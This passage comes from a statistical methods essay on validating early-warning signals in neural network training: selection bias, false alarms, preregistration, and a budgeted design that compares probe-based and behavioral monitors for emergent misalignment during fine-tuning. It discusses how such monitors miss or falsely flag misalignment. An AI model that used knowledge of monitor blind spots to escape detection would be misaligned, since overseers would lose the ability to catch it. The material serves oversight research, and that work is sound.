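New runs are a fair test of a fixed rule only if the researchers count all of them. If they keep only the runs in which behavior changed and the alarm came first, even a useless signal will seem to give warning.

### Studying only the runs that changed

Testing warning signs only on systems known to have collapsed hides false alarms and can make chance collapses look predictable. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations with two stable states. Nothing was pushing these populations toward a tipping point, but some shifted from one state to the other purely by chance, and those showed the usual warning signs at an elevated rate.

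The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the chance of the evidence given the outcome with the chance of the outcome given the evidence. Suppose that a signal appears in 80% of the training runs that later change and in 40% of those that don't, and that 5% of all runs change. A run with the signal then has only about a 10% chance of changing. Researchers who studied only the runs that changed would find the 80% figure but not the 40% or the 5% needed to calculate that chance.

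Another ecologist, Drake, replied that the pattern could be useful, because it might forecast shifts that happen by chance. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, tested this with a system that has only one stable state and so can't shift to another. Random noise moves its value, and a restoring force pulls it back toward zero. They simulated 20,000 series and selected those that fell at least four units (about 3.6 standard deviations) below zero. Before these excursions, variance and autocorrelation (how closely each value resembles the one before it) tended to rise more than in the full set of series.

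This happens because a large excursion needs many pushes in the same direction in quick succession. Selecting series with large excursions therefore selects series with such streaks, which raise both measures. Since this rise accompanies any large excursion, it can't show that a system is about to shift. Other systems produce false warnings without any selection. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show early-warning signals although they have no abrupt transitions.

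A study makes the same selection when it collects runs that grokked, or models that became misaligned, and then looks backward for a signal. So does a study of one striking run. Zhao and colleagues could easily find random seeds for which performance jumped as models got larger, and others for which it rose smoothly. Unlike most ecologists, researchers who train networks can list their runs beforehand and report on every one.

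### Missing alarms and late alarms

Even among runs that changed, leaving some out can make the alarm appear to precede the event. In an invented example with ten such runs, the alarm came 900, 500, 300, 200 and 100 steps before the event in five, and 100, 200 and 400 steps after it in three. The other two had no alarm.

| Runs counted | Number of runs | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| All runs, with a missing alarm ranked below any late one | 10 | 0 |
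| Runs with an alarm | 8 | 150 |
| Runs with an alarm before the event | 5 | 300 |

If more than half of the runs have an alarm, researchers can include the runs without one when they calculate the median lead time, because only the rank of those runs affects it. To include them in a mean, researchers would have to make up a lead time for each.

Dropping late alarms guarantees a positive median lead. If a signal's leads are just noise, centered on zero with a standard deviation of 500 steps, the positive leads still have a median of about 340 steps. Counting only timely alarms nearly doubled the median lead in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*.

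Xu's studies of the commutator defect leave out more runs. He trained 108 networks on modular arithmetic, using six operations, six learning rates and three seeds. Networks trained on four of the operations grokked at every learning rate, which makes 72 grokking runs, but the power law for lead times uses only the 43 "with detectable onset". Many of the missing 29 probably had the highest learning rates. The alarm requires a defect of at least 20, and at those rates the defect peaked at only about 20 to 60. A fit on logarithmic axes has to leave out runs without a positive lead, but a claim about how much warning the defect gives should include all 72. If the other 29 had no early alarm, the median lead across all 72 would lie between the seventh and eighth shortest leads of the 43.

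Leaving out grokking runs that had no alarm matters less in the SCAN experiments of *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*. There was one such run, and including it lowers the median lead from 6,200 to 6,000 steps.

### Three kinds of negative run

A false-alarm rate depends on which negative runs the researchers use. Howe distinguishes three kinds:

- Unfinished runs, which would have changed with more training.
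- Runs that settled on another solution, so that more training would probably not help.
- Blocked runs, which the researchers built so that the change can't happen.

An alarm in an unfinished run may be a correct warning. Suppose 20 runs have not changed by step 10,000 and eight of them have had an alarm, so the false-alarm rate appears to be 40%. The researchers train all 20 for another 10,000 steps, and six of the eight change while the other 12 don't. That leaves 14 runs without a change, two of which had an alarm, so the false-alarm rate is now 14%.

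Xu trained 12 networks without weight decay as controls and tracked a measure of how recent weight updates were spread over different directions. The measure fell before grokking in all 12 ordinary runs. It also fell in one control, which grokked at step 41,700. If Xu had stopped training shortly before that step, the fall might have counted as a false alarm. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) uses as negatives all runs of one architecture that failed to generalize within the training budget, so its negatives may include some that would have grokked with more training.

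Runs that settled on another solution are often the hardest test of a warning signal, because much of their internal activity can look like progress. In one set of arithmetic runs, Howe found no signal that could give warning with a false alarm rate of 5% or less. Some networks that never generalized showed more internal progress than the successful ones did before their events.

When researchers block the change in a run, they know that any alarm in that run is false. But blocking the change can also remove the conditions that would have set off the alarm, making the measured false-alarm rate lower than it would be in ordinary training.

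### What a handful of runs can show

Each run counts as one piece of evidence because all its measurements share the same initial weights and order of training data. Measuring a hundred checkpoints instead of ten dates the change more precisely within that run, but it gives little evidence about whether the signals and the change would appear in the same order in another run.

Even separate runs may not be fully independent. If runs come in groups of m that share a model or dataset, n runs carry about as much information as

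> n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

independent runs, where r is the correlation between results in the same group. The 24 dangerous runs in the study by Nghiem and colleagues formed eight groups of three. If r were 0.5, they would count as 12.

Researchers comparing two signals should again subtract one lead from the other within each run before taking the median, because the difference between the two median leads can be misleading. Suppose an internal signal leads the change by 100, 500 and 900 steps in three runs, and a behavioral signal leads it by 600, 0 and 400. The medians are 500 and 400, so the internal signal's advantage appears to be 100 steps. But the differences within the runs are −500, +500 and +500, with a median of 500.

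The sign test uses only the direction of each difference. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also ranks the differences by size, so a small reversal counts for less than a large one. With very few runs, neither test can give a convincing result. The next table shows the smallest possible p-value, which occurs when the internal signal leads in every run. It also shows the highest plausible false-alarm rate, at 95% confidence, when the same number of negative runs produces no false alarms. This rate comes from the formula used earlier for zero harmful replies.

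| Runs | p-value if the internal signal always leads | Highest plausible rate after no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.06 | 45% |
| 6 | 0.03 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 26% |
| 30 | below 0.001 | 10% |
| 59 | below 0.001 | 5% |

Six runs can be enough to show that one signal tends to come first. But ten negative runs without a false alarm are still compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 26%, and it takes 59 such runs to lower that figure to 5%.

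A few runs are also enough to estimate a range for the median lead. If six independent runs have different leads, the range from the shortest to the longest has a 97% chance of containing the true median. Golwala's eight grokking runs had leads of 500 to 1,300 steps, so the median lead for similar runs is almost certainly in that range. The range doesn't measure how often the alarm would go off in runs that never grok.

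### Predicting when a model learns to copy

Howe ran the most thorough test so far of whether an internal signal can predict a change in new runs. The change is the one described earlier, when a model learns induction, the ability to continue repeated sequences by copying. For example, if a text contains "Mira Okafor" and later "Mira" again, a model with this ability will predict that "Okafor" comes next.

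The ability depends on two attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. A previous-token head copies information about each word to the next position, so the position of "Okafor" also carries the information that "Mira" came before it. When the model reaches the second "Mira", an induction head in a later layer uses this information to find "Okafor" and raise its probability. The induction head can't work until the previous-token head has formed, so Howe used the previous-token head as a precursor. A one-layer model has no later layer in which to use the information.

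Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings and different random seeds. The training texts came from an artificial language in which each token depends on the one before it, with passages repeated at varying distances. The event was the first time a model's advantage on repeated text reached 2 nats and stayed there for two evaluations. An advantage of 2 nats makes the correct token about seven times as probable. The alarm went off when a first-layer head's previous-token score reached 0.10.

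| | Precursor | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between alarm and event | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Median lead | 975 steps | 50 steps |
| Shortest lead | 825 steps | −25 steps |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the alarms came in exactly the same order as the events. The two signals did equally well by this measure, but the loss rule's alarm usually came when the jump was about to happen or already under way. Howe therefore argues that researchers should always report the correlation together with the lead. The lead alone isn't enough, because an alarm at a fixed step can also have a long lead.

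The precursor showed which models would change first. The events came between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a range of 1,750 steps, and the precursor narrowed the forecast for each run to an interval about 300 steps wide. Howe set this width using 15 of the runs, and the event fell within the interval in all of the other 15.

The timing of the early behavioral ramp, a slight improvement in copying before the jump, did not help predict the timing of the event (correlation −0.03).

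The experiment also included 15 blocked runs. Ten used models trained on the same language without repeated passages, so copying would not help them, and five used models with only one layer. None triggered an alarm. Howe had predicted that the previous-token head would form even without repetition, but its score never exceeded 0.061. In this simple language, a model can predict the next token from the current one alone. The ten runs without repetition were easy negatives because removing the need for copying also removed the precursor.

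### A language that set off false alarms

As a harder test, Howe designed a "trap language", where the next token depends partly on the previous one. A previous-token head is useful there even to a model that can't learn to copy. The precursor raised a false alarm in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400.

The results from the two languages show that a false-alarm rate applies only to the kind of negative run that produced it. The same rule gave no false alarms in ten blocked runs, then false alarms in all ten runs of another set. Testing more of the easy negatives would not have revealed the problem.

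Howe repaired the alarm by requiring both the previous-token head and a small improvement in copying at the same evaluation. The combined alarm gave no false alarms in the blocked runs of either language. In ten trap-language runs where copying developed, it put the events in exactly the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

The repaired alarm is partly behavioral, so its lead doesn't show that looking inside the model was enough. It can't go off until the behavioral signal has crossed its threshold, so that signal crossed at least 1,900 steps before the event in half of the runs. On its own, though, the behavioral signal also crossed too early, and only temporarily, in two of the ten runs.

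The behavioral part probably determined the timing as well. In every run Howe used to study the size of the lead, the alarm came 74% to 90% of the way to the event, so a combined alarm with a lead of 1,900 steps must have come at about step 5,400 or later. In the blocked runs, the previous-token head had formed by step 4,400. If it formed as early in the other runs, the behavioral condition was the last one met before the combined alarm.

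An alarm based only on internals, the early rise of the induction head's own score, also worked in the trap language. It had no false positives and a correlation of 0.988 with the event, but its median lead was 550 steps. The alarm that included behavior and also had no false positives gave more than three times as much warning.

### Whether the comparison with training loss was fair

Howe set the loss threshold in hindsight, using an "oracle sweep" over many values. This favors the loss rule only on the quantity that the sweep optimizes. That quantity was probably rank correlation, since the preregistered comparison used no other measure, and the threshold with the best correlation may not give the longest useful lead.

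These two goals can conflict. Suppose that event dates have a standard deviation of 430 steps, roughly what the range in Howe's 30 runs suggests. Two loss thresholds might then perform like this:

| Hypothetical loss threshold | Average lead | Standard deviation of the lead | Correlation with the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 steps | 90 steps | 0.98 |
| Loose | 600 steps | 200 steps | 0.91 |

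Selecting the threshold with the best correlation would favor the strict one, but many developers would prefer the loose one if it gave few false alarms. It would be fairer to compare each signal's longest lead at the same false-alarm rate. Howe's own protocol for forecasts requires choosing thresholds on training runs and capping false alarms at 5%, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate for the loss rule.

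Even with a better threshold, the loss rule may still be late. Until a model starts to copy, its loss can fall only to the lowest level possible without copying. Blocked runs with similar text can reach about the same level, so a threshold above it would give false alarms in those runs. If the threshold is below that level, a model can't reach it until copying has begun. This argument doesn't apply to more specific behavioral tests.

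Howe also did not preregister the comparison of leads. On the measure that Howe did preregister, the precursor and the loss tied. Howe reports the tie as a failure of that measure and presents the difference in lead alongside it. The explanation is convincing, since a forecast that arrives with the event is of little use, but the 925-step gap between the medians is then a finding from the first set of runs that still needs its own test.

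There is therefore good evidence that the precursor appears before the event in these models. Its advantage over training loss is large but depends on one choice of loss threshold. The trap language is evidence against the broader claim that internal signals always warn earlier.

### Fixed rules on new runs

Howe then fixed the rule completely, recorded it and applied it once to new runs. In the first two of these blind tests, Howe forecast that the event would come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm.

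| What was new | Events inside the forecast interval | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 1,012 steps |
| Different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 988 steps |

These results are good evidence that the lead was not an accident of the first 30 runs. But they test only the precursor, so they don't confirm its advantage over the loss.

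A fixed interval can't work if training speeds up or slows down. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between alarm and event became 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size had nearly the same effect. Across 80 runs with different settings, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the way to the event. Howe therefore replaced the fixed interval with a multiple of the alarm step:

> 1.11 × alarm step ≤ event step ≤ 1.36 × alarm step

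In a third blind test, at a new learning rate, all five events fell inside this interval. But for an alarm at step 5,500, the interval runs from step 6,105 to step 7,480, a width of 1,375 steps compared with 300 for the old one. That is nearly as wide as the range of steps at which events occurred in the original 30 runs, so five hits out of five are weaker evidence than they seem. The events came at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step, which suggests that a narrower interval would also have worked.

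This relation is more informative than the power law for the commutator defect because the timing of the alarm changed in proportion to the timing of the event. For the commutator defect, a fixed alarm step fit the data almost as well as the power law.

Howe's experiments on grokking show why warning signals need to be tested on new runs. One internal signal that needed no labels had a lead of 34,200 steps in its first validation. In a preregistered retest, it gave false alarms on new negative runs and turned out to respond mostly to Howe's changes to the training process. Another forecaster, which combined several signals, had a median lead of 10,400 steps on new seeds. It lost that lead when Howe changed how the weights grew, because the features that had kept its false alarms low no longer behaved as before.

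Public checkpoints offer a test on models that the researcher didn't train. Howe examined five sets of checkpoints from the Pythia suite. After 1.07 billion tokens of training, the precursor was present, with a score of 0.37, while the copying advantage was only 0.022 nats. By the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, the advantage had jumped to 9.7 nats. In two generations of OLMo, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, the precursor also came first:

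| Model family | Precursor first above its threshold | Copying first above its threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 8 billion tokens | 12 billion tokens |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion tokens | 21 billion tokens |

These are checkpoint dates, so the true gaps could be shorter or longer. They do show that the order isn't limited to models trained on artificial languages.

Suites with only one run for each configuration can't show whether a precursor predicts differences between runs with the same settings. Howe says that public suites all have this limit, but that is no longer true of the smaller Pythia models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses checkpoints from ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with a different random initialization for each run. It finds that some abilities appear abruptly and at random points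 in training, when a model learns the attention patterns they require.

The extra seeds may not help for induction. The jump falls between two checkpoints, the second at twice as many tokens as the first, while the slowest of Howe's 30 models took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest. All ten Pythia seeds could easily change between the same two checkpoints. Abilities that appear later, or at more varied times, would be better candidates.

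### Preregistration and blinded scoring

Preregistration means recording the signals, thresholds, event definition, planned runs and main comparison before the results exist. Researchers can still explore the data afterwards, but readers can tell which results were predictions. For example, Howe reports a tie between the precursor and the loss, and readers know that the longer lead was not the original basis for the comparison.

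Howe's predictions are recorded in a public code repository that only Howe manages. An author can set the dates on such records, so an independent registry would provide stronger evidence of when each rule was fixed. Neither kind of record can rule out an unreported trial run, but Howe reports many failures, including four preregistered criteria for abandoning a claim, which makes selective reporting less likely. Still, one person designed the experiments, trained the models and scored the results, and the main evidence concerns one ability in very small networks. A replication by another group would add more than further tests by Howe.

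Blinding keeps knowledge of the outcome from influencing choices that a preregistered plan may leave open, such as whether to discard a damaged checkpoint or how to handle an unclear reply. A useful model is PRoBE, a medical study design for testing biomarkers, which are measurements that indicate a disease or predict its course. Researchers collect and store specimens from a whole group of patients before anyone knows who will become ill. Once the outcomes are known, they randomly select patients with and without the disease. The laboratory then measures those patients' specimens without knowing who had the disease.

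*A Scaled Proteomic Discovery Study for Prostate Cancer Diagnostic Markers* followed this design. The staff who prepared and measured the samples did not know the patients' clinical data until they had finished. The researchers also randomized the order of the measurements and reserved 30% of the data for an independent test of the final combination of markers.

Stored checkpoints can take the place of specimens:

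1. The researchers list the runs they will train and save checkpoints from all of them on the same schedule.
2. They fix both alarm rules, the event and the performance that would count as success.
3. After training, one person dates the events and randomly selects runs with and without one.
4. That person replaces the names of the runs with codes and gives the checkpoints to someone who doesn't know the outcomes.
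5. The second person applies both rules to each run in order of training, using only the checkpoints available up to each step.
6. They combine the alarms with the outcomes only after both sets of dates are final.

Random selection saves work when events are rare, because researchers need to measure only some of the many runs without the event. If they study equal numbers of runs with and without the event, they can still estimate the false-alarm rate from the runs without it. But they can't directly use that sample to estimate what share of alarms are correct, because the event is much more common in it than in ordinary training.

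When stored checkpoints are scored, an alarm also can't affect the outcome. If a developer stops a live run because of an alarm, nobody finds out whether the event would have happened.

The required performance should depend on what the alarm is for. A screening test for ovarian cancer might need to flag no more than 2% of healthy women and detect at least 20% of cancers a year before diagnosis. A training study could require an alarm at least 500 steps before the event in 80% of the runs where it occurs, with false alarms in no more than 5% of negative runs. Showing that the false-alarm rate is that low would take at least 59 negative runs, and more if any of them triggered an alarm.

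## Designing a comparison under one fixed budget

Negative runs, frequent checkpoints and large samples of responses all cost money, so researchers have to decide how much to spend on each. The example study uses fine-tuning runs similar to the worked run and has a budget of 240,000 units. One unit pays for generating and grading one response.

### The claim and the event

The researchers begin by writing down the claim they will test:

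> The internal alarm typically comes at least 200 steps before the behavioral one when both have the same total budget over 50 monitored runs and are set to a false-alarm rate of 5%.

The claim includes a number of runs because the resources used to calibrate the internal signal have to be divided among the runs that later use it. The 200-step margin equals the spacing between checkpoints, and a shorter lead would be of little use to a developer.

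The event is the first checkpoint at which at least 10% of responses are harmful, if the next checkpoint also meets this level. In the worked run, this happens at step 6,000. The level should be absolute. Howe at first dated events to the point where a run reached half of its own maximum, but switched to fixed levels after outliers broke this kind of rule twice. The researchers also have to define what counts as harmful. Haseeb and Tahir count a misaligned reply only if the judge gives it at least 70 out of 100 for coherence, while *An Emergent Mirage* requires a score above 50. A rambling reply could therefore count as harmful under only one of these rules, which could change the date of the event.

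### Runs, checkpoints and responses

Each run should sample as many responses as a developer would for monitoring, here 1,000 over 10,000 steps. Sampling more per run would test a stronger behavioral monitor, so any extra precision should come from adding runs.

| Purpose | Runs | Units per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrating the internal signal | 20 without the event | 1,000 | 20,000 |
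| Testing for false alarms | 60 without the event | 2,000 | 120,000 |
| Comparing alarm dates | 20 with the event | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Dating the event afterwards | The same 20 | 3,000 | 60,000 |

Half of the budget goes to negative runs because a 5% false-alarm rate is hard to estimate from a small number of them. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) shows the same problem for monitors of AI agents. Its method sets a threshold only if it can guarantee the false-alarm limit with 95% confidence. With 23 independent negatives, it could not set one even for a limit of 10%. With 100, it chose a threshold that should have kept the rate below 8.9%, but the rate on new test data was 18.7%.

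The length of the runs also matters, because a run that looks negative after one pass through the training data may not be negative after several. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that suppressed emergent misalignment for one pass, but the misalignment returned when training continued.

The budget doesn't cover training the runs. But if a developer has to train some of them only to calibrate the probe, that training counts toward the internal monitor's budget.

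### Fifty small samples or ten large ones

The researchers can split the 1,000 responses into 20 at each of 50 checkpoints or 100 at each of 10. Suppose they require three harmful responses before raising an alarm, in case the judge mislabels one, and the judge in fact makes no mistakes. They can require all three at one checkpoint or count the total since the start of the run.

| Schedule | Three harmful responses needed | 50% chance of an alarm by step | 95% chance by step |
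|---|---|---|---|
| 50 checkpoints of 20 | At one checkpoint | 5,800 | 6,600 |
| 10 checkpoints of 100 | At one checkpoint | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| 50 checkpoints of 20 | In total | 5,000 | 5,600 |
| 10 checkpoints of 100 | In total | 5,000 | 6,000 |

Small samples detect the change poorly if the researchers test each checkpoint separately. At step 5,000, one response in 20 is harmful, so a sample of 20 contains one harmful response on average and rarely three. The monitor then discards that evidence and starts again at the next checkpoint.

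Ten large samples do better partly because the change happens to begin exactly at a checkpoint, which gives it 1,000 steps to grow before the next one. If it began 500 steps after a checkpoint, the next sample would miss it in 54% of runs, and the alarm would come 1,500 steps after the change began.

### Pooling responses over time

Counting the total removes most of the penalty for small samples. The monitor samples one response per ten steps on average, and u steps after the change begins, a response is harmful with probability u/20,000. The expected number of harmful responses after s steps is therefore

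> ∫₀ˢ (1/10) · (u/20,000) du = s² / 400,000

Three are expected after about 1,100 steps. The formula doesn't include the size of each sample, so any reasonably fine schedule gives about the same result.

Industrial statisticians reached a similar conclusion about factory measurements. In *Control Charts and the Efficient Allocation of Sampling Resources*, Reynolds and Stoumbos (2004) held the number of measurements per hour fixed and compared taking single measurements often with taking groups of measurements less often. Charts that accumulate evidence worked best with single measurements. Charts that test each sample alone worked best with groups, but were still worse than the accumulating charts in almost every respect except simplicity.

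A weak behavioral scoring rule can therefore be mistaken for an advantage of the internal signal. If the researchers read the internal signal at the same 50 checkpoints, its alarm typically comes at step 4,600. The behavioral alarm comes 1,200 steps later if they test each sample of 20 alone, but only 400 steps later if they pool the same responses, so 800 steps of the apparent lead come from ignoring behavioral evidence. Pooling the internal readings too would hardly change when their alarm comes, because the signal becomes obvious within a few checkpoints.

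A simple total stops working when the judge makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary responses, a negative run will collect about ten false flags, and the total will almost certainly reach three. The CUSUM method solves this by subtracting a little for every response that the judge doesn't flag. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, recommend a version for monitoring surgeons that adjusts for each patient's risk. In a training study, prompts can take the place of patients, since some draw more false flags than others. If p is the usual chance of a flag for a prompt and R is the increase in the odds that the researchers want to detect, the scores are

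> flagged: log[R / (1 − p + Rp)]
>
> not flagged: log[1 / (1 − p + Rp)]

Without CUSUM's reset at zero, a long uneventful period would lower the running total so far that it could hide a later change. Steiner and Woodall simulated a surgeon whose patients died at the expected rate, followed by six deaths in a row. After the sixth death, CUSUM was above its alarm threshold in every simulation, while a running total without the reset was above its own threshold in 32%.

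To detect a rise in flagged responses from 1% to 5%, we score each flagged response about +1.61 and each unflagged one about −0.04. With 20 responses per checkpoint, this is roughly the same, after rescaling, as adding one point per flagged response and subtracting half a point per checkpoint. An alarm at 3.5 points has a false-alarm rate of about 3% and typically comes at step 5,400 in the worked run. Testing each checkpoint's sample alone for three flagged responses has a false-alarm rate of 5% and gives an alarm at step 5,600.

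Pooling therefore gains much less when the judge is unreliable. If the change can begin at any point between checkpoints, ten samples of 100 with an alarm at five flagged responses do about as well as the pooled rule, with a typical delay of about 1,300 steps for both. Researchers should work out the best rule for their own judge and budget rather than assume that pooling is always much better.

### Dating the event from stored checkpoints

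The live responses are too few to date the event precisely, but the researchers can sample many more from stored checkpoints after the run. They can use bisection to avoid testing every checkpoint. They test the middle one, and if fewer than 10% of its responses are harmful, they conclude that the event came later and discard the earlier half. Seven tests are enough for 100 checkpoints, or four if the live responses have already narrowed the event to 16 checkpoints.

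The budget allows 750 responses for each of these four tests, which gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points near the 10% level. That corresponds to about 220 steps in the worked run. This error affects the lead times but not the internal advantage.

More tests can't remove all the uncertainty, since checkpoints close to the event have almost the same rate. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, therefore look for any point whose rate is close enough to the target, not the exact crossing. Their algorithm concentrates samples where they are most informative. In their experiments with at least 1,000 candidates, it beat ordinary bisection with repeated sampling, so bisection is reasonable for a run with 100 checkpoints.

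Researchers can also save fewer checkpoints and recreate the missing ones by repeating part of the training, as long as the repeat is exact. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, tested for exactness by continuing training twice from the same checkpoint and requiring the weights, optimizer state and raw outputs to match bit for bit. Two runs that have diverged can still have the same accuracy, so matching accuracy is not enough to show that a repeat is exact.

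None of these later responses may count toward the live behavioral alarm, because a developer watching the run would have had only the 1,000 responses and would not have known which checkpoints needed 750 more.

Bisection also assumes that the behavior never falls back below the threshold after crossing it. The three-phase runs in *An Emergent Mirage* violate this assumption. In a run that went from risky advice to safe advice and back, bisection would start near step 1,050, in the middle of the safe phase. It would find little misalignment there and discard the whole first phase, where the misalignment began. Abilities can also fade without a change in the training data. Howe found that a small Pythia model partly lost its copying mechanism late in training.

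It is safer to sample the whole run coarsely first, find the earliest interval in which the behavior rises above the threshold, and bisect only that interval. This can still miss a brief rise between two coarse samples.

### Three monitors at equal cost

The study compares three ways for a developer to spend 1,000 units per run:

- **Internal only.** The developer reads the probe at 50 checkpoints and never samples responses.
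- **Behavioral only.** The developer grades 20 responses at each of the 50 checkpoints and pools them.
- **Triggered.** A cheaper internal reading with a loose threshold decides when to grade 200 responses, and the alarm goes off if three of them are harmful.

Suppose an internal reading based on 100 prompts takes four units of the budget and calibration takes 20,000. Spread over 50 later runs, calibration takes 400 units per run. This leaves 600 units per run for the internal-only monitor's readings, which can then use 300 prompts each. The larger readings lower the noise from 0.05 to 0.029 if it all comes from differences between prompts. The behavioral monitor needs only an estimate of the judge's error rate, which the researchers can measure on the starting model with few enough units to ignore here.

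| Monitor | Calibration | Internal readings | Graded responses | Typical alarm in the worked run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal only | 400 | 600 | 0 | 4,400 |
| Behavioral only | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Triggered | 400 | 200 | up to 400 | 4,600 |

These dates again assume a perfect judge, which favors the two monitors that grade responses. The triggered monitor uses at most 400 responses but raises its alarm 400 steps before the behavioral monitor does, because it takes large samples only when triggered.

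The result depends heavily on how many runs share the budget spent on calibration. In the next table, the behavioral monitor always gets the same total budget as the internal-only monitor.

| Later runs | Calibration per run | Total per run | Behavioral alarm | Internal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 10,600 | 4,400 | 0 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 2,600 | 4,600 | +200 |
| 50 | 400 | 1,000 | 5,000 | +600 |
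| 200 | 100 | 700 | 5,200 | +800 |

A developer with only two runs to monitor would do just as well spending the money on responses. The count of runs should also stop at the next recalibration, which Nghiem and colleagues recommend whenever the starting model's alignment changes.

The same trade-off appears in the monitoring of ordinary abilities. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer test questions correctly. This cut the time to evaluate a checkpoint from about an hour to three minutes, but collecting the labels and training the probe still took the most compute. For one test, the labels required eight sampled answers to each of 10,000 questions. The simplest probe, a linear one, was also not accurate enough. It scored 0.58 on average, where 0.5 is guessing, the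 same as a prediction from the training loss. A larger probe scored 0.79.

The triggered monitor has good theoretical support. Xie and colleagues review a method that uses the evidence so far to decide when to take the next measurement. It reduced the resources used for observation by more than half while keeping the detection delay within 10% of the usual method's, and did substantially better than skipping measurements on a fixed schedule. In *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design*, Lubenia and Banerjee (2025) prove a related result for switching between two measurements, one of which is more informative but uses more resources. Their method returns to the more informative measurement when the other suggests a change, and its delay stays within a constant of the delay from always using the more informative one.

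The proof assumes that both measurements can detect the change. If a probe doesn't respond to a new kind of misalignment, it will never trigger a behavioral test. Lubenia and Banerjee limit how many times in a row their method can take the less resource-intensive measurement, and a developer could similarly schedule a few behavioral tests whatever the probe shows.

The comparison should use a strong behavioral monitor. Checkpoint tests alone can work well. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, stopping early avoided emergent misalignment in five of seven combinations of model and seed while keeping at least 90% of the performance on the intended task. A developer could also replace some graded responses with output probabilities. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses the difference between the log-probabilities of fixed misaligned and aligned answers as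 its main behavioral measure. The paper's judge gave only about ten distinct alignment scores, so a misalignment rate with a cutoff of 30 mostly counted how often the judge gave one particular score.

Everything except the signal should stay the same. *Doomed from the Start* (2026), a study of stopping AI agents early when they are going to fail, changed only the scorer and kept the pipeline and detection target fixed. A probe saved up to 4.2 times as much as a scorer based on simple behavioral features. Adding those features to the probe brought no further gain, which suggests that the probe already captured their useful information. But the paper tested only features that take little compute, so a better behavioral monitor might have narrowed the gap.

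### The results table

The study would report its results in a table like this one, which uses invented numbers. The table counts missing alarms as late and compares alarm dates within each run before taking the median.

| | Internal only | Behavioral only | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per run, including calibration | 1,000 | 1,000 | 850 |
| False alarms in 60 negative runs | 3 | 2 | 1 |
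| Alarms before the event in 20 runs | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Median lead time | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,350 |
| Median advantage over behavioral only | +500 | | +300 |
| 95% range for that median | +200 to +800 | | +200 to +600 |
| Earlier, tied, later than behavioral only | 15, 2, 3 | | 16, 2, 2 |

These results support the claim. The internal alarm came first in 15 of the 18 runs without a tie (p = 0.008), and the whole range for the median lead meets the 200-step margin. The false-alarm rates are less certain, since three false alarms in 60 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

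Other results would lead to different conclusions:

| Range for the median internal advantage | False alarms | Conclusion about the claim |
|---|---|---|
| +200 to +800 | Similar and close to 5% | Supported |
| −400 to 0 | Similar and close to 5% | Refuted at this cost |
| −200 to +600 | Similar and close to 5% | Open: more runs needed |
| +200 to +800 | 12 of 60 internal, 2 of 60 behavioral | Open: the internal threshold is too loose |

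If only the triggered monitor beats the behavioral one, the probe is still worth using to decide where to sample responses. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* notes that an internal reading that takes little compute can be useful in this role even if it adds no predictive information.

Even a supported claim can reflect how few graded responses the budget allowed instead of the order in which the network changed. To separate the two, researchers can re-test stored checkpoints from some of the event runs with ten times as many responses and compare the alarms again. In the worked run, the earlier comparison at equal false-alarm rates showed that the internal signal led by only 100 steps with 10,000 responses. If a lead of several hundred steps remained in real runs after this test, it would be much stronger evidence that the probe had detected something the model's responses did not yet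 show.
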